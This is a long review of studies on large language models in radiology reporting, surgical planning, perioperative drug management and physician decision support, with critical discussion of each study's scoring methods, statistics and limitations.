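This is above zero only if *p* is more than one half, so a reader who expects to be wrong more often than right should decline to answer. The threshold depends on the penalty, and a penalty equal to the gain is fairly mild for medicine. If a wrong diagnosis lost 40 points instead of 10, the reader should answer only when the probability of being right is above 80%.

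The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need about 99 more right answers than wrong ones to match the radiologists, and about 76 more right than wrong to match Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, but raw accuracy doesn't penalize wrong guesses. Much of the gap in points therefore seems to come from models giving wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

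According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. The problem was worst among models with specialised medical training and open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. This is a drawback for hospitals that prefer a downloadable model because it can run on their own computers and keep patients' data on site.

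The exam has a separate index for handing cases over to a radiologist. It combines how reliable the model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. A model needs to do well on all of these. For example, a model that answers 120 of the 200 cases and gets 108 right is 90% reliable and covers 60% of the cases. It could reach 100% reliability by answering only the five easiest cases, but the radiologist would still have to read the other 195. If it chose the 80 cases to hand over at random, its remaining answers would be no more reliable than if it had answered all 200. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on this index. Meta had recently cut the model's fabrication rate nearly in half, mainly because the model refused to answer more often.

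A model's ability to abstain reliably matters most if a hospital wants it to settle some cases alone. Under supervision, a radiologist still reads every scan, so an answer of "I don't know" doesn't reduce the reading, though it can suggest where to spend more time. Confident mistakes are the most dangerous because the radiologist gets no hint to look twice.

The researchers plan to keep adding models to the exam. Chatbots improved so fast on the first version that these scores may already understate what the newest ones can do. But a higher accuracy score alone wouldn't be enough to judge a model. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models but not the highest score once confident errors were penalized.

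### Systems trained on radiology reports

The company Harrison.ai trained its model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, on about 6.5 million imaging studies. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues at the company report testing it on a mock version of the British exam for radiologists, which they wrote because the real one is not public. Each sheet has 25 abnormal X-rays and is worth up to 125 points. The strongest version of the model, which can also use the company's other models, had a median score of 86.5 and passed 62.5% of the sheets. GPT-5.4 had a median of 44 and Claude Opus 4.7 a median of 23, and neither passed any.

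The test setup put the chatbots at a disadvantage. The company ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, which is too little to describe a complicated X-ray in much detail. A language model graded the answers. The gap was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where Harrison.Rad 1.5 chose the right diagnosis in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 78%, and GPT-5.4 was slightly better at telling left from right.

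An older format of the exam is closer to daily work, because about half of its X-rays are normal. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed only 24% of the sheets in this format. The version that had done best on the abnormal X-rays passed 16%, which Mall and colleagues attribute to its tendency to describe too much on normal images. In practice, a radiologist would have to delete the extra findings from the draft, or patients might get follow-up scans they don't need.

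The previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, was independently tested in a 2025 challenge run by the hospital group Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology. Raters found 65.4% of its drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of reports written by radiologists. Since raters rejected some of the radiologists' reports too, one radiologist may reject a draft that a colleague would have signed. Harrison.ai states that neither version is cleared for clinical use anywhere.

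Developers often grade drafts automatically by comparing their wording with the original report. Mall and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. The original report described worn discs and joints in the neck at length. A model's answer, "Cervical spondylosis", correctly named the condition but scored zero for word overlap. On another measure, which compares meaning, the useless answer "Pelvic asymmetry" scored about as well as the correct one. Ratings by radiologists are slower and more expensive, but they at least measure whether the report is right.

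### Drafts in a working hospital

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published trial of AI-drafted reports in routine care, at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. The researchers connected their own model to the reporting software. Within seconds of an X-ray, the model drafted a report from the image, an earlier image and the reason for the examination. Radiologists could open the draft as a template, correct it and sign it.

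Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 readings that used a draft report from the model with 11,980 that the same radiologists had done before they started using it. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model were no faster than before, so a general speed-up in the department probably doesn't explain the drop.

Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The number of later corrections barely changed, with 16 before and 17 after. The radiologists who used the drafts seem to have edited them rather heavily, with median changes amounting to 31% of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits were probably stylistic, but the radiologists would not have changed so much if they had been signing the drafts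 without reading them.

This is good evidence that drafting can save time, but the drafts were not assigned at random. Radiologists may have opened the template more often for simple X-rays, which would exaggerate the time saved. The peer review was also too small to rule out a modest change in accuracy. For example, if 5% of ordinary reports contained a serious mistake, a comparison of 400 ordinary reports with 400 written from drafts could easily miss a rise to 7%.

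The study also compared each radiologist's work with and without drafts on different patients. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore could not show what the same radiologist would have written about the same X-ray without a draft. Reading in a draft that the lungs are clear could lead a radiologist to look less carefully, a form of automation bias. The average could stay the same even if drafts helped radiologists catch some findings and led them to miss others.

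*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in Munich in which the same three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays twice, once with a tool that suggests the next words in grey as they type and once without it. They could press a key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. They wrote 7.8% faster with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

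Results varied widely among the three radiologists. One was 27% faster with the tool and accepted 68% of its suggestions. Another accepted 41% and took 9% longer, though that increase could also be chance. This slower radiologist still gave the tool four out of five for improving writing speed, so hospitals should time their staff and not just ask them. For the reports that took longest without help, the tool cut the time taken by 18%.

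The tool offers a suggestion only when the model gives its next words a probability above 50%. This differs from the abstention that Radiology's Last Exam rewards, because the probability measures how predictable a word is, and routine phrases are very predictable. In almost any chest X-ray report, "pneumothorax" is likely to follow "no pleural effusion or", whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax. Pellegrini and colleagues found that the X-ray clearly influenced the suggestions, but so did the usual patterns of report language. A threshold like this might therefore suppress unusual findings more than false reassurances.

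### Junior radiologists and the extra pneumonias

Bai, Zhang and colleagues tested Janus-Pro-CXR, a model small enough to run on a laptop, at three Chinese hospitals (*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, 2026). They randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists either to edit the model's drafts or to write reports on their own. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group reported the chest X-ray, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the patient received a result.

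Five experienced radiologists rated the juniors' reports on a five-point scale. Reports that began as the model's drafts averaged 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others, and took 18.3% less time. In 54% of cases, at least three of the five radiologists preferred the report written with the model. A majority preferred the model's unedited drafts in only 30% of cases, so the juniors' editing appears to have mattered.

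Each group had ten radiologists, so a few quick or careful ones could shift the averages. The statistical test didn't allow for this, because it treated the 296 patients as the sample. The trial also left out patients who had earlier chest X-rays for comparison, so the main results don't cover judging whether something has changed, which is much of a radiologist's work.

Bai and colleagues mention only in their discussion that radiologists with the model diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of the patients, and those without it in 36.1%. Both groups saw the same patients, so the difference is about 48 people. The drafts may have helped the juniors find pneumonias that their colleagues missed, or may have led them to diagnose pneumonias that weren't there. To find out, someone would have to check the extra cases against CT scans, laboratory tests or the course of the illness.

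Bai and colleagues think the model made the juniors more confident, and give the example of "possible bilateral bronchitis" becoming "bilateral bronchitis". They count this as an improvement, which it is if the patient has bronchitis. But the X-ray contains the same evidence either way, so if a junior removes "possible" because the draft was worded confidently, the report loses information. The experienced raters may still prefer the firmer report because it reads better.

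The study also shows how much specialised training mattered. In a separate test on 300 older X-rays, raters gave Janus-Pro-CXR's drafts an average of 3.22 out of five. GPT-4o, a general model already old at publication, got 1.70, and Janus-Pro-CXR's base model got 1.57. Even the specialised model had trouble with fractures and other subtle findings.

### Aidoc's First Read

On 30 November 2026, the company Aidoc released results for First Read, which drafts complete reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. The product is investigational, and the evidence comes from Aidoc. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which radiologists had used the tool. For CT scans, they found discrepancies that were likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of reports written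 with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

Aidoc presents these as reductions of 45% and 31%. In absolute terms, that is 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. That would still be a large benefit for a hospital that reads hundreds of scans a day, and a bigger improvement in accuracy than Huang and colleagues could detect at Northwestern. However, the company calls the study preliminary, and unless scans were randomly assigned to be read with First Read, the difference could also reflect easier cases or better radiologists.

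In the announcement, "peer-review" means that radiologists grade each other's reports, as many departments do routinely, not that a journal has reviewed the study. The reviewers judged the reports by their own reading of the images, and radiologists often disagree. At Northwestern, several people rated each report, and they were unanimous on its clinical accuracy only 61% of the time.

By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had given First Read its Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not clear the product for sale.

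### Whether patients are better off

All these hospital studies measured how long reports took to write and what other radiologists thought of them. A better report helps a patient only if it leads to different or earlier treatment, and the researchers didn't follow patients to see whether it did.

In a second part of the Northwestern study, Huang and colleagues had software scan the model's draft reports for eleven weeks for an unexpected pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. They looked for cases that needed urgent attention and left out patients with recent chest surgery, whose doctors would expect some air. The software flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and 56 of these showed a pneumothorax. Radiologists had called the treating team about 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria, and the software caught 24 of them. Radiologists had described eight of the nine it missed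 as small, suspected or uncertain.

About one alert a day is manageable, especially for a condition this rare. The alerts came a median of 24 seconds after the scan, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to call. Most patients with a pneumothorax can probably wait that long. But an emergency department sent one patient home after a first reading missed a large pneumothorax, and called the patient back six hours later. Another patient's pneumothorax went unnoticed for 11 hours, until the patient's blood oxygen suddenly dropped.

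Clinicians never saw the alerts, because the researchers ran the software in the background to test it. Doctors who saw them might have treated these two patients hours earlier, or might have dismissed the alerts as more false alarms. A trial that showed the alerts for a random half of patients could measure the difference, but it would have to run for a long time, because the 12 hospitals had only 33 such cases in eleven weeks.

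## Planning an operation

A surgical plan consists of several decisions that need different information. The surgeon decides whether to operate by weighing the likely benefit against the risks and against what would happen without surgery. This requires scans, test results, an examination, and a sense of how frail the patient is and what the patient hopes to gain. The choice of procedure depends more on detailed anatomy and on what the surgeon and the hospital do well. Preparing the patient, for example by stopping blood thinners in time, mostly requires facts from the record, such as drugs, kidney function and blood tests. Explaining the risks requires reliable figures for similar patients and knowledge of what matters to this one.

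A chatbot can use only the information that someone types in or the hospital's software passes on. Cheng and colleagues had imagined GPT-4 working from the images too, but most studies since then have given the model a summary written after a clinician had examined the patient and interpreted the scans. Details missing from the summary can change the answer. Salman, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*, describe a test on slipped discs in which GPT-5 was 75% accurate with the radiology report alone and 85% when it also had a clinical summary that a person had prepared.

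### Whether a pancreatic tumour can be removed

The best evidence that a chatbot helps surgeons comes from pancreatic cancer. Surgery offers the only chance of a cure, but just 15% to 20% of patients have a resectable tumour at diagnosis, according to *Consensus in determining the resectability of locally progressed pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (Wittel, Lubgan and colleagues, 2019). A tumour is resectable if the surgeon can expect to remove all of it safely. If the cancer has not spread to other organs, this depends mainly on how far the tumour reaches around the large blood vessels next to the pancreas.

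Radiologists measure a pancreatic tumour's contact with a blood vessel in degrees, because the vessel looks like a circle in cross-section. According to *Surgical Considerations for Neoadjuvant Therapy for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, a resectable tumour touches none of the major arteries and at most half the circumference (180°) of the nearby veins. A borderline tumour might touch up to half the circumference of the artery that supplies the bowel, or involve a vein that the surgeon can rebuild. If the tumour reaches further around that artery, or blocks the veins beyond repair, it is locally advanced and surgeons generally consider it unresectable.

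In an ordinary report, these details can be scattered over several paragraphs. In *GPT Can Boost Efficiency in Pancreatic Cancer Reporting, Help Categorize Resectability*, Dargan (2023) reports that Rajesh Bhayana, the Toronto radiologist who also led the study of clinical histories, often noticed that surgeons missed important findings when they first read a report. Bhayana and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4 could reorganise the reports in their study, *Large Language Models for Automated Synoptic Reports and Resectability Categorization* (2024).

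The study used the CT reports of 180 consecutive patients from 2018. Two radiologists read the reports and set the correct answers for 14 features, such as tumour size and contact with each vessel, and for resectability under the criteria of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. GPT-4 then turned each report into a structured one with the same 14 fields and made almost no mistakes, with a recall of 99.6% and a precision of 99.7%.

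Surgeons who specialise in the liver, bile ducts and pancreas judged whether pancreatic tumours could be surgically removed, using both the original radiology reports and structured versions produced by ChatGPT-4. They were right in 76% of cases with the original reports and 83% with the structured ones, which also took them 58% less time to assess, according to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 produces 'near perfect' pancreatic cancer radiology reports*. About seven more patients in every 100 would be put in the right category, a substantial gain when the category helps to decide who gets an operation.

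Much of the gain probably comes from the structured format rather than the language model itself. Radiologists could fill in the fields themselves, and a randomised trial called *SCANPatient* is designed to test this with a 63-field form, which took radiologists a median of four minutes to complete in a pilot study. GPT-4 saves that time and works even when radiologists prefer to write free prose. But when information about an artery is missing, a radiologist can look at the scan again, while GPT-4 can only leave the field empty or guess.

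Bhayana and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge resectability by itself. It was right in 67% of cases with a plain prompt, 83% when the prompt included the criteria, and 92% when it also had to reason step by step. With the best prompt, it scored higher than the surgeons who read its reports. The right answers came from two radiologists who applied written criteria to a text, not from what surgeons later found at the operation. A model with the same criteria in its prompt has an advantage on that test, while a surgeon might depart from the criteria because of experience with rebuilding veins and lose points. The higher score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 would choose better patients for surgery.

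MDedge notes that the structured reports contained a few clinically significant errors, for example about the artery to the liver. Bhayana wants surgeons to have the original report as well, and a team from several specialties to review each tumour. Keeping both reports is sensible, but if a surgeon reads both in full and the reading times simply add up, the work takes about 40% longer than with the original alone. The time saved therefore depends on surgeons checking the original only for details that could change the decision.

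A later Toronto study examined treatment plans instead of reports. *LLMs need to cite sources for decision-making* (Carey, 2025) describes how researchers gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 the current guidelines and summaries of 328 pancreatic cancer cases, then compared the models' plans with those of the hospital's tumour board. GPT-4o's plans conflicted with the board's in 8.8% of cases, and DeepSeek V3's in 1.5%. These are very good results, but radiologists had already written the case summaries. The errors were also serious. DeepSeek V3 sometimes misjudged a blood vessel's involvement, and GPT-4o tended to recommend too much treatment.

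### Why agreement with surgeons is an imperfect standard

Most studies of surgical plans, like the tumour board study, score a model by how often it agrees with a team of specialists. This makes sense only if specialists mostly agree with each other, and they often disagree.

Wittel and colleagues asked five experienced pancreatic surgeons to judge the same scans of 200 patients with borderline or locally advanced tumours in a German trial. One surgeon considered complete removal impossible in 72% of the cases and another in 91%. The surgeons knew what the patient's own hospital had decided, which probably made their answers more alike. A program that ignored the scans and called every tumour unresectable would have agreed with the second surgeon in 91% of the cases.

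The surgeons mostly agreed about whether a tumour touched an artery. They disagreed more about the veins, and about what to conclude from the same anatomy, especially in borderline cases. Depending on the surgeon, 17% to 27% of overall verdicts differed from the result of applying guidelines to that surgeon's own measurements.

Suppose a model is scored by how often it agrees with the team on decisions with two options, and the team picks the better option 90% of the time. A perfect model would score 90%. A model that was as good as the team but made unrelated mistakes would score 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that made exactly the same mistakes as the team would score 100%.

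If two operations are equally good, disagreeing about which to choose isn't a mistake. If one is better, you can't tell from a low agreement score whether the model or the team was wrong. In a study that Salman and colleagues review, a team of specialists recommended spinal cord stimulation, an implant that relieves pain with electrical pulses, for 91% of 93 patients. GPT-4 recommended it for 46%. Following GPT-4 might have denied many patients an effective treatment, or the team may have recommended the implant too often. To find out, researchers would have to track the patients' later pain and complications.

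Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, propose a better test. Researchers would record the surgeon's first plan, the model's advice and the final plan. Independent assessors would then judge whether the plan had got better or worse, accepting any option that was defensible with the information available at the time. Surgeons without the model should also get a second look at the case, because some would improve their plans just by thinking again.

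### Which operation, and how much to remove

Surgeons treating a suspicious lump in the thyroid have to decide how much of the gland to remove and whether to take out lymph nodes in the neck. They can leave cancer behind if they remove too little, or make the operation bigger for no benefit if they remove too much. *ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and DeepSeek R1 in preoperative decision-making for thyroid surgery* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with a team of five surgeons on 123 patients in Guangzhou. For each patient, the models and the surgeons got the same results from ultrasound, blood tests and any needle biopsy, and answered the same two multiple-choice questions.

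The table shows how often each model agreed with the surgeons. The last two columns separate the patients by what pathologists found after the operation.

| Model | Extent of thyroid removal | Lymph nodes | Both decisions | Both, cancer (83 patients) | Both, benign (40 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 62% | 69% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini Advanced | 67% | 35% | 24% | 7% | 60% |
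| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 80% | 56% | 59% | 50% |

The overall figures are low partly because a plan had to match on both decisions. DeepSeek R1 matched on the thyroid in 67% of cases and on the nodes in 80%. If the two were unrelated, it would match on both in 54% of cases, close to the actual 56%. Real operations involve many more decisions, so a model that is fairly good at each one may still rarely produce the same full plan as a surgeon.

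Gemini Advanced's plan for the lymph nodes matched the surgeons' in only 11 of the 83 patients with cancer. It usually suggested removing fewer nodes or none, and Zou and colleagues worry that this would leave cancers undertreated. They may be right, but they describe removing the nodes nearest the tumour as standard even without visible spread, and some of Gemini's plans may have been reasonable under guidelines that are more cautious about preventive removal. The study did not follow the patients, so it can't show whether the surgeons' larger operations prevented any recurrences.

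Zou and colleagues repeated each question until the model gave the same answer twice in a row, whereas a busy surgeon would probably ask only once. All 123 patients had surgery, so the study couldn't test whether a model would recognise someone who shouldn't have an operation.

Newer models have been tested on more detailed planning. A cholesteatoma is a pocket of skin that grows in the middle ear and destroys bone. Surgeons often treat it with a mastoidectomy, which removes diseased bone behind the ear. In *Comparative performance of Gemini and DeepSeek large language models*, Işık, Baklacı and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 the records of 121 patients who had surgery at a Turkish hospital. Four ear surgeons graded the models' plans. For the operation, Gemini averaged 76 points out of 100 and DeepSeek 74, a difference too small to show which model was better. For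 the care afterwards, Gemini averaged 68 and DeepSeek 62.

A score of 76 is hard to interpret because a plan could get the most important choice wrong and still score 70. That choice, whether to keep or remove the back wall of the ear canal, was worth 30 points. Another 10 points were for choosing between a microscope and an endoscope. The surgeons had used a microscope alone in 112 of the 121 cases, so a model that always chose the microscope would have earned nearly all of those points. DeepSeek did much worse on the eight endoscopic cases. The choice of instrument can depend on the surgeon's training and the hospital's equipment, which aren't in a patient's record.

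The same four surgeons wrote the scoring rules, set the right answers and graded the models, and their answers matched the operations the hospital had performed. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts what this hospital does. This may partly explain the weaker results for aftercare, where 35 of the 100 points depended on antibiotics and 20 on when to remove the ear packing, since hospitals can reasonably have different routines for both.

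Salman and colleagues tested two models on 90 published spine surgery cases. The models agreed moderately with experts on whether the patient needed an operation, with a kappa of 0.42 for ChatGPT-5 Pro and 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement on the type of procedure was lower, with kappas of 0.15 and 0.25 respectively. Surgeons usually need more help choosing the procedure, such as whether to fuse the vertebrae as well as relieve pressure on a nerve, than deciding whether to operate.

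### When several treatments are defensible

*How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?* (Dietrich, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2025) tested the chatbot on three hand surgery cases chosen because they had no single right answer. ChatGPT-4o had to diagnose each patient, propose an operation and comment on preparation and aftercare. One patient was a 68-year-old woman with advanced arthritis at the base of the thumb, which surgeons may treat by removing a small bone, replacing the joint or fusing it. The others were a 29-year-old athlete whose broken wrist bone had not healed and a woman with carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist.

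The researchers approached about 300 hand surgeons and trainees in Switzerland, and 52 rated ChatGPT-4o's answers from 1 to 5. The average ratings for clinical relevance were 3.9 for the trapped nerve, 3.8 for the thumb and 2.7 for the athlete's wrist. The proposals were mostly conventional. ChatGPT-4o listed the accepted operations for the thumb but could not identify the best one for this patient, and it barely adapted the wrist treatment to an athlete. It often left out the patient's job, dominant hand and personal goals, which frequently determine the choice of treatment in such cases.

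Some of this comes from how the researchers used the chatbot. A surgeon who didn't know the patient's job would ask, but the researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a single standard prompt for each case. A longer conversation might have produced a more personal plan. Even so, a surgeon who pastes in a short summary would get much the same generic answer.

The raters also disagreed strongly with each other. Their agreement was 0.11 for clinical relevance and 0.22 for diagnostic accuracy, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. If the researchers had taken one surgeon's preferred operation as the right answer, the model's score would have depended largely on which surgeon they picked. The numbers may also be unreliable, because the paper gives the same averages for diagnostic accuracy as for how clearly ChatGPT-4o justified its choice of treatment.

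For cases like these, a chatbot is more useful for listing options than for choosing one. A surgeon can quickly check whether an option is reasonable, and may notice one they had not considered.

### Stopping blood thinners

Preparing a patient for surgery looks like a better task for a chatbot, since much of it follows written rules. Patients who take blood thinners bleed more during an operation, but stopping the drug raises the risk of a clot or a stroke. When to stop depends on the drug, the patient's kidney function and the type of surgery. The timing also matters for spinal anaesthesia, because the anaesthetist puts a needle close to the spinal cord, and bleeding there can paralyse the patient.

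*Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* (Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız, 2026) tested four recent models on 100 invented patients, 48 of whom had complications that made the guidelines hard to apply. The models were prompted to follow a 2022 European guideline. Two experienced anaesthetists rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

All four models were good at deciding whether to stop the drug, with 91% to 99% of ratings in the top two categories. They varied much more on when to stop it, from 56% to 95%. For the type of anaesthetic, only 40% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's ratings were in the top two categories. Most of its worst-rated choices were for spinal anaesthesia, and it often justified them with a stock assurance that the blood tests were fine and the spinal injection was safe. A tired reader could easily accept this assurance, because a careful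 anaesthetist would write the same thing after checking.

The models also differed on whether the operation should go ahead.

| Model | Operations postponed | Decision to proceed or postpone rated completely inappropriate | Raters would follow the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3% | 12% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 12% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47% | 30.5% | 52.5% |
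| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47% | 28% | 48.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 shared the lowest rate of completely inappropriate decisions but, like the detector that never flags a collapsed lung, it never recommended postponing an operation. Every time a rater judged Claude's plan completely inappropriate, the patient needed a delay. DeepSeek and Qwen made the opposite mistake and recommended many needless postponements. The rating scale treated the two mistakes as equal, although a needless postponement delays the operation by a few days or weeks, while failing to postpone could cause a dangerous bleed.

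The last column is the most useful one for a hospital, because a plan that is right about the drug but wrong about the anaesthetic still has to be corrected before it is safe. Even with the best model, the anaesthetists would have followed only about half of the complete recommendations. The study used only two raters at one centre, and the researchers asked each question once and didn't test any anaesthetists on the same cases. But the models were recent and had been told which guideline to use, so outdated technology is not a good explanation for the errors.

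*Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots* (Bellini, Panizzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which models rated how risky an anaesthetic would be. Pooled agreement with clinicians was 90%, with a plausible range of 42% to 99%. Agreement was high for typical patients but dropped to 64% for complex ones, for whom the rating matters most. Every study reported some benefit, so the reviewers suspect that negative results went unpublished. In a simulation that Barone and colleagues cite, a model given the guideline on surgical antibiotics still gave advice with clinically significant risks in two of 20 cases, for example by failing to repeat a dose.

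### Explaining the risks

Before an operation, patients need to understand the risks, the alternatives and what would happen without surgery, but consent forms are often too difficult to follow. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 rewrote forms from 15 US academic hospitals. The rewriting lowered the median reading level from that of a university student to that of a pupil aged about 14.

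Simplifying text can remove information. When an LLM edited Korean consent material for liver surgery, the sentences became shorter and more readable, but reviewers rated the descriptions of the risks lower than in the original. None of the studies of LLM-written consent material that Koliou and colleagues review showed that patients understood more or made better decisions. A surgeon can check a rewritten form against the original once and then use it for many patients, so supervising this use takes fairly little work.

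A risk estimate for one patient is much harder to check. If a chatbot gives a patient a 12% risk of a serious complication, the number may have no basis. Koliou and colleagues recommend that a statistical model tested on real patients calculate the risk, and that the LLM only explain the result without changing it. Even a correct estimate doesn't settle whether to operate. A frail patient with bowel cancer may face a high risk from surgery and a worse one without it, so the surgeon also has to compare the alternatives and ask which outcomes the patient cares about.

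### Trials and patient outcomes

No published randomised trial appears to have compared how surgeons plan operations with and without a chatbot, and no study appears to have shown that a chatbot's help with planning improved patients' outcomes. Physicians have taken part in randomised trials of chatbot advice on managing patients, but those trials used written cases outside surgery.

The surgical trials closest to operative planning tested other tasks. Barone and colleagues describe one in which 40 surgical residents practised consultations about weight-loss surgery. Those who trained with an LLM and a structured guide communicated better than those who studied alone, but the improvement may have come from the guide rather than the LLM. In another trial, 14 physicians used a chatbot called PEACH to help write assessments before surgery. The chatbot did not save time overall, though *Advancing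 Perioperative Medicine With AI* reports time savings for more experienced physicians and for patients of moderate complexity.

One trial did measure patients' recovery, but it began after the operation. Researchers randomly assigned 300 orthopaedic patients to send their questions either to an agent based on GPT-4 or to physicians. Patients who used the agent had better physical function early on, even though its answers were less accurate than the physicians'. After six months there was no significant difference, and 39 patients had dropped out of follow-up.

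## Diagnosis and treatment advice

General medicine has the randomised trials that surgery lacks. Since late 2023, several research groups have given physicians written cases and let some, chosen at random, use a chatbot. The trials cover diagnosis, which usually has one right answer, and management, which means choosing what to do, such as which tests to order, which drug to give, or whether to refer the patient or wait. Patients with the same diagnosis can need different plans.

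A 2025 trial of management advice, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gives the example of a 2 cm nodule found by chance in a hospital patient's upper lung, with a high chance of being cancer. The best next step may be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or a planned one if the hospital can ensure it happens. A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan, and one with a short life expectancy might just have repeat scans. A chatbot given only the nodule's size and position can offer a likely diagnosis, but it has no basis for choosing between these plans.

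A model can diagnose well and still give a poor second opinion. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which second opinions from human experts, in some settings, changed the treatment more often than the diagnosis. It was not always possible to tell whether the first or second opinion was more accurate.

### Diagnosing with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. About half of the physicians were still in training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers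 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The plausible range for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The physicians with GPT-4 were not clearly faster either.

The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 by itself, three times each, and its median score was 92%. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the chatbot, yet they gained little from a tool that could do much better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians' prompts may explain this. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians got no training. The physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first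 impression. The trial didn't test either explanation.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Only four of the rubric's 19 points are for the final diagnosis and next steps, while the other 15 are for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against them. A physician who recognises the disease straight away may not bother to write out the evidence against two alternatives, but a chatbot will do so whenever prompted. GPT-4's 92% is therefore mainly a score for written reasoning, not the share of cases in which it named the right disease.

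### Choosing what to do

Goh and several of the same colleagues ran the management trial at about the same time, with 92 physicians and five cases. The physicians got the information in stages, as they would with a real patient, and had to adjust their plans accordingly. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians with GPT-4 also took longer, 13.4 minutes per case compared with 11.5. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

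The trials don't show that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis. The plausible range for the gain in the management trial was 2.7 to 10.2 points, which overlaps with the range in the diagnosis trial. Some questions in the management trial were about diagnosis, and the physicians with GPT-4 did 12 points better on those. The different results may just reflect chance or the choice of cases.

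Longer answers tended to score higher in the management trial. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage of using GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. This may overcorrect, since an answer can be longer because it contains more good ideas. But physicians can also gain points by copying more of the chatbot's text.

The graders gave no penalty for wrong answers, so a plan with five good actions and one dangerous one scored as well as one with only the five good actions. In a separate analysis, they rated how much harm each answer could do and found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it. The physicians with GPT-4 thought of more helpful actions, but their plans were no less likely to include something seriously harmful.

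### Whether the model or the physician goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, followed up on the suggestion that physicians needed a better way to work with the model. They gave 70 physicians the same six diagnostic cases that Goh and colleagues had used. The model was again GPT-4, but it now had detailed instructions to analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, and point out where the two differed. One group saw the model's analysis before writing an answer. The other group answered first, pasted the case and their answer into the chatbot, and could then revise their answer.

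The physicians who answered first averaged 75% before they consulted the model and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85%, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The differences between 82%, 85% and 87% could all be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten percentage points between the two groups of physicians. But the group that saw the model's analysis first did significantly better on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps.

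The rise from 75% to 82% may overstate what the model contributed, because those physicians also got a second look at the case. After they saw the model's advice, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by a single point. Improvements outnumbered deteriorations by about four to one, which is a good result if the deteriorations are no more serious than the improvements.

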